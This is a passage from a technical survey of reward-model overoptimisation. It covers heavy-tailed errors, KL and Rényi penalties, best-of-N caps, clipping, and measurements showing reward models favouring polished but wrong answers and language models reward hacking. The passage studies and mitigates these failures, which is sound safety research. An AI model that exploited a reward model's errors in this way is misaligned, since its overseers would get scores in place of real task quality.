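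Heavy-tailed errors also tend to cluster more than light-tailed ones at extreme levels. Suppose engineers produce each new design by modifying the previous one, so that 80% of the previous error carries over and a new independent error is added. This differs from best-of-N, where the draws are independent. If the new errors are normal, neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.8, yet θ equals 1. A normal error that exceeds a high threshold usually does so by only a small margin, so 80% of it is below the threshold.

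If the fresh errors follow a power law with index 3, an error that exceeds the threshold does so by a margin proportional to the threshold. The probability that 80% of such an error is still above the threshold is 0.8³, or about 51%. The extremal index is 1 − 0.8³ = 0.49, so very large errors come in clusters of about two.

These results apply to extremely high thresholds. At ordinary thresholds, normal errors with a correlation of 0.8 do cluster noticeably. The extremal index also describes only the errors. Two sequences of designs can have the same θ even if one has good and bad designs within each cluster and the other has only near-copies. Selection can find a better design only in the first sequence.

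## Limits on selection and whether they help when tails are heavy

Best-of-N leaves the source of options unchanged, but training a language model on a score changes the answers it produces. The usual safeguard is a penalty on how far the trained model moves from the original one. Training then tries to maximize

E[U] − β × KL,

where E[U] is the expected score of the trained model's answers, KL is their KL divergence from the original model's answers, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A reward model is usually most accurate on answers like those in its own training data, so staying close to the original model should keep its errors small.

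If an answer has probability P₀ under the original model and P under the trained one, the KL divergence is the average of ln(P/P₀) over the trained model's answers. Because of the logarithm, making a very rare answer much more common adds little to the divergence. For example, raising an answer's probability from one in a billion to one in a thousand adds only about 0.014. If that answer scores a million, the same change adds 1,000 to the expected score.

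### High scores at almost no KL divergence

Kwa and colleagues prove that this problem affects every heavy-tailed score. If the original model's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, there is a policy (a rule that gives each possible answer a probability) with an expected score as high as we like and a KL divergence from the original model as close to zero as we like.

To prove it, let the mean score be 0 and let S(t) be the probability that a score exceeds t. Let c be any target and t a threshold above c.

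1. Multiply the probability of every answer that scores above t by one common factor, so that these answers have total probability c/t. Scale down all other answers equally.

2. Answers above t now add more than (c/t) × t = c to the expected score. The rest add an amount that approaches 0 as t grows, because their average approaches the original mean. The expected score therefore ends up at c or higher.

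3. The ratio P/P₀ takes only two values, so the KL divergence is

   (1 − c/t) ln[(1 − c/t) / (1 − S(t))] + (c/t) ln[(c/t) / S(t)].

The first term goes to 0 because both probabilities in it approach 1. The second term is less than (c/t) ln(1/S(t)) because c/t is less than 1.

4. For any positive a, however small, a heavy tail eventually stays above e^(−at). Then ln(1/S(t)) is below at, and the second term is below ac. Since a can be as small as we like, the KL divergence goes to 0.

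Step 4 fails for light tails. With a unit exponential tail, for example, the second term approaches c.

The next table applies this construction to the Student world with c = 10. The expected score is 15 because scores above t average about 1.5t when the tail has index 3.

| Threshold t | New probability of a score above t | KL divergence | Expected score | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
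| 100 | 10% | 1.2 | 15 | 0.003 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.17 | 15 | 0.00003 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 15 | below 0.000001 |

Best-of-N would need roughly 6,000 draws to reach an expected score of 15, which is a KL divergence of about 7.7.

Kwa and colleagues show that writing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, as a language model does, doesn't prevent the penalty from failing. The model can produce any distribution over finished texts by giving each next token the probability it has in that distribution among texts with the same beginning.

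### What happens to true value

The policies in the table barely change true value, and with so little KL divergence no policy could improve it much. For any policy and any positive s,

E[V] ≤ (KL + ln E₀[e^(sV)]) / s,

where E₀ is an average over the original model's answers. If V is standard normal there, ln E₀[e^(sV)] is s²/2, and the best choice of s gives

E[V] ≤ √(2 × KL).

With a KL divergence of 0.02, expected true value can rise by at most 0.2, no matter how the policy chooses its answers. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if V is light-tailed, any gain in its expected value vanishes as the KL divergence goes to 0. Neither this result nor the construction above requires error to be independent of true value.

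The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. In the Student world, a score above 1,000 appears about once in 4.7 billion answers, so if a method learns from the model's own samples, those samples might never include one. Kwa and colleagues also point out that many other policies do well on the same objective. They think it more likely that training increases both the expected score and the KL divergence without limit, in which case true value might also grow.

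They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence near a fixed target. In the second row of the table, selecting for large errors raises the expected score by about 90 points per unit of KL divergence, while using one unit to select for true value would raise it by at most 1.4. A policy that maximizes expected score at a fixed KL divergence would therefore use nearly all of that divergence to select for errors. An objective that uses a bounded function of the expected score is also risky. Once the expected score is high enough, the policy can improve the objective further only by reducing the KL divergence, which returns true value to its starting level.

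### The penalty with light-tailed error

When the average of e^(U/β) over the original model's answers is finite, exactly one policy maximizes the penalized objective. It gives each answer a probability proportional to the answer's original probability times e^(U/β). For any other policy, the objective is lower by β times that policy's KL divergence from the best one.

Since U = V + X, the weight is e^(V/β) × e^(X/β). If V and X are independent, the first factor changes only the distribution of V and the second only that of X. Expected true value is then

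E₀[V e^(V/β)] / E₀[e^(V/β)].

This formula does not depend on the error. As 1/β grows, expected true value increases at a rate equal to the variance of V under the new policy, so relaxing the penalty always raises it. Expected true value approaches the maximum of V, or grows without limit if V has no maximum.

Error still reduces the improvement for a given KL divergence. When V and X are both normal, each rises to an average of 1/β and contributes 1/(2β²) to the KL divergence. Expected true value is therefore √KL, compared with √(2 × KL) for a perfect score. At the KL divergence of best-of-100, which is 3.6, expected true value is 1.9 for the penalized policy and 1.8 for best-of-100.

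Kwa and colleagues state this result for any light-tailed V and X, with V unbounded, as β goes to 0. Their proof uses the weight e^(U/β) for every β, so it requires the average of e^(sU) to be finite for every positive s, but a light tail guarantees this only for some s.

The theorem holds for normal errors but not for errors with exponential tails. Suppose V is standard normal and the error is Laplace with variance 1. The average of e^(U/β) is finite only if β is above 1/√2, or about 0.71. As β falls towards that value, the expected error and the KL divergence grow without limit, but expected true value only approaches 1.41. When β is below 1/√2, no policy is best, because some policies make the objective arbitrarily large. With this error, expected true value under best-of-N also levels off at 1.41.

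The guarantee also requires V and X to be independent. If they aren't, expected true value changes with 1/β at a rate equal to the covariance of U and V under the new policy, which can be negative. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives a weaker guarantee that doesn't require independence. If all errors lie in a range of width M, the expected error can't change by more than M√(KL/2). This limits the added error but doesn't ensure any improvement. In one version of the paper's five-output example, the output whose score most exceeds its true value is one that the source already produces half the time. Even best-of-2, whose KL divergence is below 0.2, then lowers true value from 0.31 to 0.18.

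### Capping the number of draws

Best-of-N makes no option more than N times as likely as it is in the source. A cap on N therefore prevents increases as large as the one in the second row of the table, where the KL penalty allows a policy that makes scores above 1,000 about 47 million times as likely. If the score has a finite mean, the cap also keeps the winner's expected score finite.

A cap on N, the number of options compared, protects true value only if it stops selection before true value starts to decline. Yano and colleagues estimate the N at which wrong answers catch up with right ones when scores are normally distributed, but choosing N reliably requires some options whose true value is known.

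If error is normal, the cap gives up real improvement. In the normal world, stopping at N = 100 gives an expected true value of 1.8, while N = 10,000 would give 2.7. But that improvement would have taken many more draws. For bounded V and normal error with standard deviation σ, Gui and colleagues calculate that raising a top score of a by one point requires multiplying N by roughly e^(a/σ²), or about 55 when σ = 1 and a = 4.

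Soft best-of-N is a gentler alternative that picks one of the N options at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). When λ is 0, every option is equally likely, and as λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. It gives little protection when the raw scores are heavy-tailed, because an option with an enormous score gets nearly all the probability. Khalaf and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing each score with its rank between 0 and 1 when they tune λ, so no option's weight can be more than e^λ times another's.

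In a test on 60,000 answers to one question, true value equalled the score except in the top 5% of answers, where it fell as the score rose. Once N reached about 50, soft best-of-N with the best λ gave about 10% more true value than ordinary best-of-N.

Finding the best λ requires true values for a sample of answers. If the calibration curve rises throughout, tuning recovers ordinary best-of-N, so its main drawback is the labelling. In that case, fixing a low λ without checking would reduce improvement and bring no benefit.

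### Clipping and transforming scores

Making extreme scores smaller doesn't change the best-of-N winner if the scores stay in the same order. This is true of taking logarithms of positive scores, for example, even if it makes the scores look light-tailed.

Clipping changes the result because it creates ties. Suppose that every score above a level L is lowered to L and that best-of-N breaks ties at random. Once at least one draw reaches L, the winner is chosen at random from the draws that do. As N grows, the winner's expected true value approaches the average true value of all options that originally scored L or higher.

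When errors follow a Student's t distribution, clipping scores at the level that 3% of options exceed gives an average true value of 1.40 for large N, whereas ordinary best-of-N would return to 0. Clipping at a score of 20 gives only 0.15, because most options that score above 20 do so through error. When errors are normal, clipping at the top 3% limits the average true value to 1.6, although the top 0.01% of options average 2.8.

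With a KL penalty, the size of the scores matters as well as their order. Any bounded transformation removes the heavy tail, so a policy can no longer get an unlimited expected score with almost no KL divergence. However, if the transformation keeps all the scores distinct, relaxing the penalty still moves probability towards the highest scores. In the Student world, expected true value then returns to the average. Clipping avoids this because all clipped answers get the same score, so relaxing the penalty does not shift probability from one to another.

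Clipping does the most harm when true value is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading program, whose profits are heavy-tailed. Clipping its reward removes any incentive to account for very large gains or losses. In contrast, they note that researchers who train programs to play Atari games routinely clip each change in score to between −1 and 1.

### Harsher penalties on rare answers

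Some recent projects train models without the KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two that trained models to reason this way, one of them with rule-based scores. The paper calls the penalty a last resort because it limits the damage from a faulty score but does not fix the score. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) also finds that KL is not robust enough, and studies the wider family of penalties that includes it.

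The main alternatives respond more strongly to large increases in probability. Let R = P/P₀ be the factor by which a policy multiplies an answer's probability, and take averages over the original model's answers:

- KL divergence is the average of R ln R.
- Chi-squared divergence is the average of (R − 1)².
- Rényi divergence of order α is ln(average of R^α) / (α − 1), for α above 1.
- Tsallis divergence of order α is (average of R^α − 1) / (α − 1).

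Both the Rényi and the Tsallis divergence approach KL as α approaches 1, and the Tsallis divergence of order 2 equals chi-squared.

For the three policies in the earlier table, the KL divergence falls from 1.2 to 0.02, but the chi-squared divergence rises from 47,000 to 4.7 million. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gain in expected score is never more than

√(chi-squared × Var(U)).

A limit on chi-squared therefore limits the expected score whenever the score has a finite variance, even if its tail is heavy.

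Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, derive the best policy under a Rényi limit. Unless the limit is loose enough to allow only top-scoring answers, the policy drops every answer that scores below some level τ and gives the others a weight proportional to

(U − τ)^(1/(α − 1)).

With α = 2, the weight grows in proportion to the distance above τ, much more slowly than the exponential weight from KL. The result requires |U|^(α/(α − 1)) to have a finite average. For a power-law score with index a, this means α must be greater than a/(a − 1). The threshold is 1.5 for a = 3 and rises to 3 for a = 1.5.

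They also prove that if the tail is no heavier than a stretched exponential, e^(−x^θ), the expected score under best-of-N grows no faster than (ln N)^(1/θ). They conclude that best-of-N avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart. But the bound applies to the score, and even a slowly growing score can come entirely from error. If the true value V is normal and the error is independent of it with a stretched exponential tail, the winner's true value returns to the average even though its score stays within the bound.

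A harsher penalty has the same limitation if someone relaxes it far enough. In the Student world with α = 2, the expected true value is about 2/τ when τ is large, so it falls to about 0.2 at τ = 10 and approaches 0 as τ increases.

When error is light-tailed, these penalties stop selection while it is still useful. With normally distributed error, for example, going from best-of-100 to best-of-10,000 improves the choice. That step raises the KL divergence only from 3.6 to 8.2, but it raises the chi-squared divergence from 49 to about 5,000.

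### A guarantee about true value

The chi-squared divergence also gives a lower bound on true value that does not require independence. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) proves this bound for agents that take a sequence of actions, and the same argument works for choosing one option.

Measure V and U in standard deviations from their means in the source, and let ρ be their correlation there. Then V = ρU + √(1 − ρ²)W, where W has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with U. If selection raises the expected score to m, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that m² plus the square of the change in W is at most the chi-squared divergence. In the worst case, W falls as far as this allows, so

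gain in true value ≥ ρm − √(1 − ρ²) × √(chi-squared − m²).

For best-of-N, the chi-squared divergence is (N − 1)²/(2N − 1). In the normal world, where scores are normally distributed and the correlation is 0.71, the guaranteed gain is largest at N = 3, where it is 0.39, and by N = 13 no gain is guaranteed. The actual gain is 0.60 at N = 3 and 1.18 at N = 13, and it keeps rising as N grows.

The guarantee is so cautious because it covers every dependence between error and true value consistent with the correlation. Someone who followed it when the error was independent and normal would stop after three draws. Liu and colleagues train agents to maximize a worst case of this kind. In five simulated environments, their agents had better worst-case results than agents trained with an earlier chi-squared penalty.

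### Training with artificially heavy tails

Zhang and colleagues also compared KL and Rényi penalties in actual training. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, for up to 1,500 steps on scores from an even smaller reward model. A stronger reward model, which played no part in training, stood in for true value. They evaluated the language model on 128 held-out questions every 10 steps.

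To make the scores heavy-tailed, the researchers raised each score's absolute value to the power of 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. This preserves the order of the scores, so it would not affect best-of-N. With the KL penalty, the training score generally kept rising as the model moved away from the original, while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the stronger model's score typically rose and then levelled off.

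In a second experiment, they trained a model to exploit a reward model with token strings that could be meaningless as text, and used another reward model to score the strings independently. The independent score again rose and then fell with a KL penalty, but it rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4.

These experiments support using harsher penalties, but they do not show that the form of the penalty caused the improvement. Zhang and colleagues set β to 1 throughout, and for a given policy the Rényi divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence and grows with the order. The Rényi runs therefore also had a stronger penalty. A KL penalty with a larger β might have prevented some of the collapse. Comparing runs with equal gains in training score would help separate the two explanations.

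### Best-of-Tails and a different meaning of "heavy"

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, adjust the caution of selection separately for each question. Their method draws N answers, rescales the scores to lie between 0 and 1, and picks an answer at random with a weight that depends on its score. Writing r for the rescaled score, the weight is

[1 + (α − 1)r/λ]^(1/(α − 1)),

where λ controls how strongly the rule favours high scores. This is the weighting that they derive from a Tsallis penalty. As α approaches 1 the weight becomes e^(r/λ), the soft best-of-N rule. At α = 2 it is 1 + r/λ, a linear rule based on earlier work by Huang and colleagues. With λ = 0.1, the exponential rule can make a top-scoring answer 22,000 times as likely as one that scores 0, while the linear rule can make it only 11 times as likely.

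The method sets α from the scores nearest the maximum. It assumes that the fraction of answers within a distance g of the maximum score is about g^(1/κ), estimates κ from roughly the top √N scores, and sets

α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀),

where κ₀ is the median estimate over all questions. A large κ therefore brings the rule closer to the cautious linear one.

Hsu and colleagues call the scores heavy-tailed when κ is large, meaning that many answers score close to the maximum. About 63% of answers score within 0.01 of the maximum when κ is 10, compared with 0.01% when κ is 0.5. The theorems about heavy-tailed error use the term in its usual sense, in which a few errors are enormous. Scores between 0 and 1 are bounded, so they can't be heavy-tailed in that sense.

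κ does not describe the error, because the method calculates it from scores alone. It can also change while the ranking stays the same. For example, squaring every answer's distance from the maximum doubles κ, and replacing scores with ranks makes κ equal to 1 for every question.

Hsu and colleagues ran experiments on school and competition mathematics, multiple-choice questions in mathematics and chemistry, and 805 open-ended requests. Three language models answered the questions with checkable answers, a fourth answered the open-ended requests, and four reward models scored the results. For each checkable question, they generated 4,096 answers, then tested N from 1 to 1,024 and averaged over 10 trials.

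Across these settings, true value often fell at large N under ordinary and soft best-of-N, while the linear rule stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails often reached a higher true value than the linear rule without the decline at large N. It beat all the other rules on competition mathematics with Mistral-7B and one reward model, but it only matched ordinary best-of-N in a multiple-choice setting and the linear rule in a school mathematics setting.

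These results suggest that adjusting caution for each question can help, but they don't show whether heavy-tailed error was the reason. If a question has light-tailed error and many answers near the maximum score, the method will choose cautiously and may miss the best ones. Hsu and colleagues also warn that the estimate of κ is noisy when N is below 50, and that scores that form several clusters can distort it.

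## What has been measured in real scoring models

The theorems cover what follows from light or heavy tails, but researchers have to measure which kind a real model's errors have. This requires many scores, a way to estimate a tail from its few largest values and, for the strongest tests, options whose true value is known.

### Estimating a tail from a sample

A quantile plot compares a sample with a reference distribution by plotting each sorted sample value against the reference value at the same rank. If the two have the same shape, the points lie on a straight line, whatever their means and scales. If the reference is exponential, the points for a heavy-tailed sample curve upwards more and more steeply at the top end, while those for a sample with a normal tail bend downwards. The last few points determine how we classify the tail, so a single outlier can make the result unclear.

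The Hill estimator gives a number instead. It assumes that the tail follows a power law with index a, and it estimates 1/a. If W is the next value below the k largest, the estimate is

H = average of ln(value / W) over the k largest values.

For a power law with index 3, H is about 0.33 for any k that is not too small. Researchers therefore calculate H for many values of k and look for a range where it stays level. For a standard normal sample, H is about 0.13 for the top 1% and 0.06 for the top 0.01%, and it keeps falling towards 0 without levelling off. Someone who calculated H only for the top 1% might mistake the normal sample for a power law with index 8.

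H also depends on where the scale has its zero. Adding 10 to every value from the power law with index 3 and smallest value 1 lowers H for the top 1% from 0.33 to 0.13, the same as for the normal sample. The effect fades only at much more extreme levels. This is a problem for reward models, whose scores have no natural zero. Gao and colleagues, for example, shifted each model's scores so that the original language model's average was 0.

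### From scores to errors

Both methods usually start from scores, because true values are hidden. If error is independent of true value, light-tailed scores do rule out heavy-tailed errors. An option scores above t whenever its true value is above −c and its error is above t + c, so

P(U > t) ≥ P(V > −c) × P(X > t + c).

We can choose c large enough to make the first factor on the right close to 1. The tail of the scores is then at least nearly as large as the tail of the errors shifted by c.

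The argument fails if error depends on true value. Huge positive errors might occur only on options with hugely negative true values, and the scores would then look light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that scores can be light-tailed when true value and error are both heavy-tailed, but they consider this unusual.

Heavy-tailed scores are weaker evidence of heavy-tailed error, because the large scores may reflect high true value. Error is easier to separate from true value on questions with checkable answers, because wrong answers all have the same true value and their scores differ only through error.

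### Two reward models in 2024

Kwa and colleagues published an early attempt to measure these tails in 2024. They examined a small OpenAssistant reward model, based on the 1.4-billion-parameter language model Pythia, and a medium-sized one from 2023 called Starling 7B-alpha. They collected scores for 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens each. They also had Starling score 16,000 short texts written by Meta's language model Llama 7B-chat.

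The small model's scores for random tokens looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores for the generated texts. Starling's scores for random tokens had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and an outlier on the exponential plot could have come from a heavy tail. The Hill estimate was about 0.20 over part of the range, and a steady 0.20 would indicate a power law with index 5. But the estimate fluctuated elsewhere, and Kwa and colleagues judged the plot consistent with a light tail. They gave more weight to the generated texts because a language model is a more realistic source of text than random tokens. They also searched directly for texts with extreme scores and found none high enough to produce the failure in their theorem.

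The evidence favours light tails for these two models, but it is limited. A sample of 16,000 texts provides little information about scores that occur less than once in 16,000 texts. The generated texts began with five random tokens rather than a question, so they differ from the answers that best-of-N compares. The data also didn't include true values, so they can't be used to test whether error depended on true value.

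### Explaining the decline found in 2022

Light tails seem hard to reconcile with the earlier results of Gao and colleagues, in which true value rose and then fell. Their reward models had 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and the one that stood in for the truth had 6 billion. For best-of-N, they described the change in true value by

d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence.

This rises until d = α/(2β), then falls, returning to its starting value at d = α/β. They chose the formula using data up to N = 1,000, then confirmed it with an experiment up to N = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their decline came later. At large enough d, the formula predicts a true value below that of a random draw. Independent error cannot cause this, but the prediction may only reflect their choice of formula.

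Gao and colleagues mainly blamed extremal Goodhart. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model learns to favour length even where extra length stops helping.

Kwa and colleagues reached a similar view by elimination. They argued that light-tailed error that is independent of true value should not cause a decline. The reward models they had measured looked light-tailed, so error probably depends on true value. Answers with large errors may have features that raise their reward score but make them worse. They also gave two rival explanations. A better search might find heavy tails in the open models, or OpenAI's models might have had heavy-tailed errors even if the open ones did not.

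The elimination is also incomplete because their theorem describes only what happens in the limit. Independent light-tailed errors can still produce a long decline at moderate scores, as the mixture of two normal errors did. Neither group measured the errors of the models that declined, so the cause of the 2022 result is still unknown.

A shortage of training data may also matter. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a similar design with newer models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the true values, and models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were trained on up to 300,000 of its comparisons between answers.

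Their theory treats true values as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about any others. If a fraction p of all answers is relevant to a given question, even a perfect use of the data amounts to picking the best of about 2pM answers. The gain in true value is therefore at most

σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

It is also at most σ√(2 × KL), so the smaller of the two limits applies. Doubling the first limit requires raising the amount of data to roughly its fourth power. Aouad and colleagues report that a law of this form explains 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. They recommend letting the KL divergence grow like ln(pM), because going further risks selecting for the reward model's errors. For best-of-N, this means increasing N roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons, which can be done without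 estimating the error's tail.

### Mathematics answers with the question removed

In experiments published in October 2026, Gui and colleagues used checkable answers to measure the calibration curve directly. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, generated 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems (MATH-500) and 1,319 school-level problems (GSM8K). Four reward models scored every answer twice, with and without the question.

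True value clearly declined in only one of the 16 combinations of reward model, problem set and input. In that case, the reward model Tulu-3 8B scored competition answers without the question. The share of correct winners peaked at N = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at N = 256.

To find out why, Gui and colleagues tested Tulu and one of the Skywork reward models on two other inputs. One replaced the question with a note that it had been omitted, and the other paired each answer with the wrong question. The answers stayed the same, so only the scores could change the result.

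| Reward model and input | Right answer ranked above wrong | Correctness of top 1% minus average | Best N tested | Fall by N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, question and answer | 74% | +5.4 points | 64 | 0.5 points, not significant |
| Tulu, answer alone | 58% | −3.1 points | 4 | 6.0 points |
| Tulu, question omitted | 70% | +4.9 points | 96 | 0.8 points, not significant |
| Tulu, wrong question | 61% | +2.3 points | 16 | 1.0 point, not significant |
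| Skywork, question and answer | 81% | +8.4 points | 256 | None |
| Skywork, answer alone | 80% | +10.1 points | 256 | None |
| Skywork, question omitted | 79% | +8.9 points | 256 | None |
| Skywork, wrong question | 64% | +0.5 points | 8 | 2.3 points, not significant |

Tulu did almost as well with the question omitted as with it present, so missing information does not explain its failure. The answer-alone input also presented the answer as if the user had written it, while the two control inputs kept the usual exchange between a user and an assistant. Gui and colleagues consider this change of role an important possible cause.

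The failure also extended below the most extreme scores. When Tulu scored answers without the question, a more exact calculation puts its best N at 3. The value of a fourth draw depends mainly on the calibration curve near the 75th percentile, so the curve had already turned down in the top quarter of scores. The top 1% of answers were shorter than the rest, so Tulu was not simply rewarding length. They were also slightly less likely to mark a final answer in the expected format, though the top answers were more likely to do so when the question was included.

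### Failures concentrated in code

For a broader test, Gui and colleagues used PPE, a public collection with 32 answers per question from four language models. It covers competition mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, Python programming and following instructions. They paired each of these five tasks with each of 13 reward models, making 65 pairings. For each pairing, they compared the four top-scoring answers with the average of all 32.

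The top four were worse than average in six pairings, all of them in Python programming:

| Reward model | Right program ranked above wrong | Correctness of top four minus average | Best N | Fall from best N to N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | 54% | −1.4 points | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 51% | −2.8 points | 2 | 4.3 points |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 46% | −3.9 points | 1 | 4.5 points |
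| Nemotron 340B | 48% | −6.8 points | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2 7B | 45% | −11.4 points | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling 7B | 39% | −15.7 points | 1 | 16.5 points |

Only Eurus showed a statistically clear rise followed by a fall. The last four models ranked a wrong program above a right one more than half the time, so selection did harm from the second draw onwards. This misranking explains the harm without a heavy tail. With 32 answers per question, Gui and colleagues used a measure that describes the top eighth of the calibration curve, and did not try to estimate the tail of the error.

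The wrong programs that scored highest looked more polished than other wrong programs. They were about 13% longer and slightly more likely to pass a syntax check, define the requested function and document it. They were also 13 percentage points more likely to include text outside the code and 13 points less likely to include examples and built-in tests. These are only associations, but they suggest that the reward models gave more weight to presentation than to correctness.

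The results also depended on which language model wrote the programs. The four programs Eurus scored highest were 13 points better than average when Llama 3 8B wrote them, but 12.7 points worse when Claude 3 Haiku did. The other five reward models also did well with some language models' programs and badly with others'. A reward model's test results on one language model's answers therefore may not apply to another's.

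### Budget caps on held-out questions

A fault found in one set of questions may be a coincidence, so Gui and colleagues split the questions for each pairing into two halves. If the top four answers were worse than average in one half, they used that half to choose a cap on N and tested the cap on the other half. Otherwise they left N at 32. They then swapped the halves and repeated the procedure.

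This gave 130 tests. In nine of them, eight of which were in programming, the N chosen on one half was clearly better than 32 on the other half. Averaged over all 65 pairings, the caps raised correctness by 0.85 percentage points over always using N = 32. In the six bad pairings, they raised it by 9.2 points. Soft best-of-N, applied to ranks and tuned on the same half, did about as well, with gains of 0.7 and 9.2 points. For four of the six reward models, the best N was 1, which means ignoring the scores.

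Gui and colleagues also compared three methods for predicting which tests would benefit from a cap. They scored each method by the probability that it assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen test that benefits than to a randomly chosen test that doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Probability of ranking the risks correctly |
|---|---|
| Correctness of the top four answers minus the average | 0.983 |
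| Accuracy on pairs of right and wrong answers | 0.972 |
| Spread of the top scores | 0.355 |

The difference between the first two is not statistically significant. In these data, the reward models with a fault at the top also ranked ordinary pairs badly, although the simulations with unequal spreads showed that accuracy on pairs can miss such a fault. With only nine cases to predict, either measure could still be moderately better. The top-four measure also shows roughly which N is at risk.

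The spread of the top scores performed worse than chance. The spread can be wide whether the top-scoring answers are right or wrong. This gives reason to doubt methods that set their level of caution from scores alone, such as Best-of-Tails, although Gui and colleagues could not test that method on these data.

Most of these models are old by the standards of late 2026. The 13 reward models in the PPE tests date mostly from 2024, as do the language models that wrote the answers, including Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. The Skywork models in the mathematics tests are from 2025. The failure rate of six pairings in 65 may be quite different for current reward models, and current language models produce wrong answers that are harder to recognize.

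### Ten thousand answers per problem

Yano and colleagues looked much further into the tail, using a public dataset with 10,000 answers to each problem. The dataset covers 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model, in mathematics, formal proof and programming. They scored the answers with six reward models chosen for their high positions on a 2025 ranking.

The summary statistics cover 18 combinations of a reward model with a set of mathematics answers. Right answers had the higher average score in all 18, and wrong answers had the larger variance in 16. For individual problems, both were true in 71% of cases. If scores were exactly normal, best-of-N would eventually fail in all of those cases.

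Yet overall accuracy kept rising with N. Between N = 32 and N = 8,192, it rose for all four reward models with tabulated results, from 31.5% to 34.3% for the weakest and from 33.5% to 39.5% for the strongest. When the score variances of right and wrong answers are close, wrong answers dominate the top scores only at an enormous N, so a larger variance among wrong answers is by itself a poor predictor of falling accuracy.

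The average also combines opposite trends. In a subset of problems where Yano and colleagues identified reward hacking, the strongest model's accuracy fell from 15.7% to 4.9%. Part of that fall may be due to chance. When N is 8,192 and the pool has 10,000 answers, the same top-scoring answer is chosen in most draws, so the result for each problem depends largely on whether that one answer is right.

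They also tested a stopping rule that needs no correct answers. It fits two normal distributions to the scores and assumes that the one with the higher mean represents right answers. If the other has the larger variance, the rule estimates how many draws it will take for the top wrong score to match the top right score, and stops there. For the strongest model, with N allowed to reach 8,192, the rule used 28% fewer draws and left overall accuracy almost unchanged. In the reward-hacking subset it raised accuracy from 4.9% to 8.6%, still well below the 15.7% at N = 32.

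The most direct evidence about tail shape comes from separately fitting standard distributions to the scores of right and wrong answers. Yano and colleagues did this for competition answers by Pythia-12B, an older language model, and checked each fit with the Anderson–Darling test, which gives extra weight to the tails. The next table shows how often each distribution passed.

| Scores | Normal | Student t | Skewed normal | Skewed Student t |
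|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMO, right answers | 47% | 53% | 74% | 81% |
| Skywork 1.7B, right answers | 45% | 44% | 65% | 56% |
| Skywork 8B, wrong answers | 9% | 9% | 41% | 34% |

Allowing heavier tails barely improved the fit, but allowing asymmetry improved it a great deal. The scores were often not normal, mainly because they were lopsided. The small gain from heavier tails agrees with the light tails that Kwa and colleagues found, and this analysis treated right and wrong answers separately. But a distribution can pass such a test and still be wrong about the few highest scores, which determine which answer is chosen when N is in the thousands.

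### Errors at the top or bottom of the range

Where a model makes its errors may matter more than their overall distribution. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated the result of training with a KL penalty when the reward model ranks one part of the range of true values backwards. By "tail" they mean the best answers, not the largest errors. They assumed that true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their results are exact calculations, not experiments with trained models.

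The same faults under best-of-N give these expected true values:

| N | No fault | Best 10% ranked backwards | Worst 90% ranked backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.999 |

At N = 64, a model that ranks only the best tenth of answers correctly does as well as a perfect one. This supports Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that accuracy among the best answers is what matters under strong selection. At N = 4, however, the same model does worse than a random draw. Errors at the top also do limited harm, because a model that ranks the best tenth backwards still puts answers from that tenth first. The winner's expected true value would fall to the average only if the whole top half were ranked backwards.

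Their experiments with real models tested the idea indirectly. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an open language model, on scores from rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria for each question. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, then refined them by comparing pairs of answers drawn from either a good model or a better one. GPT-4.1 also judged the results.

| Rubric for medical questions | Accuracy on pairs of better answers | Accuracy on pairs of worse answers | Trained model's win rate |
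|---|---|---|---|
| No refinement | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% |
| One pair from the good model | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% |
| One pair from the better model | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% |
| Four pairs from the better model | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% |
| Four pairs from varied strong models | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% |

(Accuracy can be below 50% because ties count as errors.) The most useful comparison is between the second and third rows. The third row's rubric is more accurate on the better answers and slightly less accurate on the others, and it produced the better model. The last row fits this pattern less well because it has the highest win rate but not the highest accuracy on the better answers. In longer training runs, models trained on the simpler rubrics improved early and then declined. The decline came later for models trained on rubrics refined with varied strong answers.

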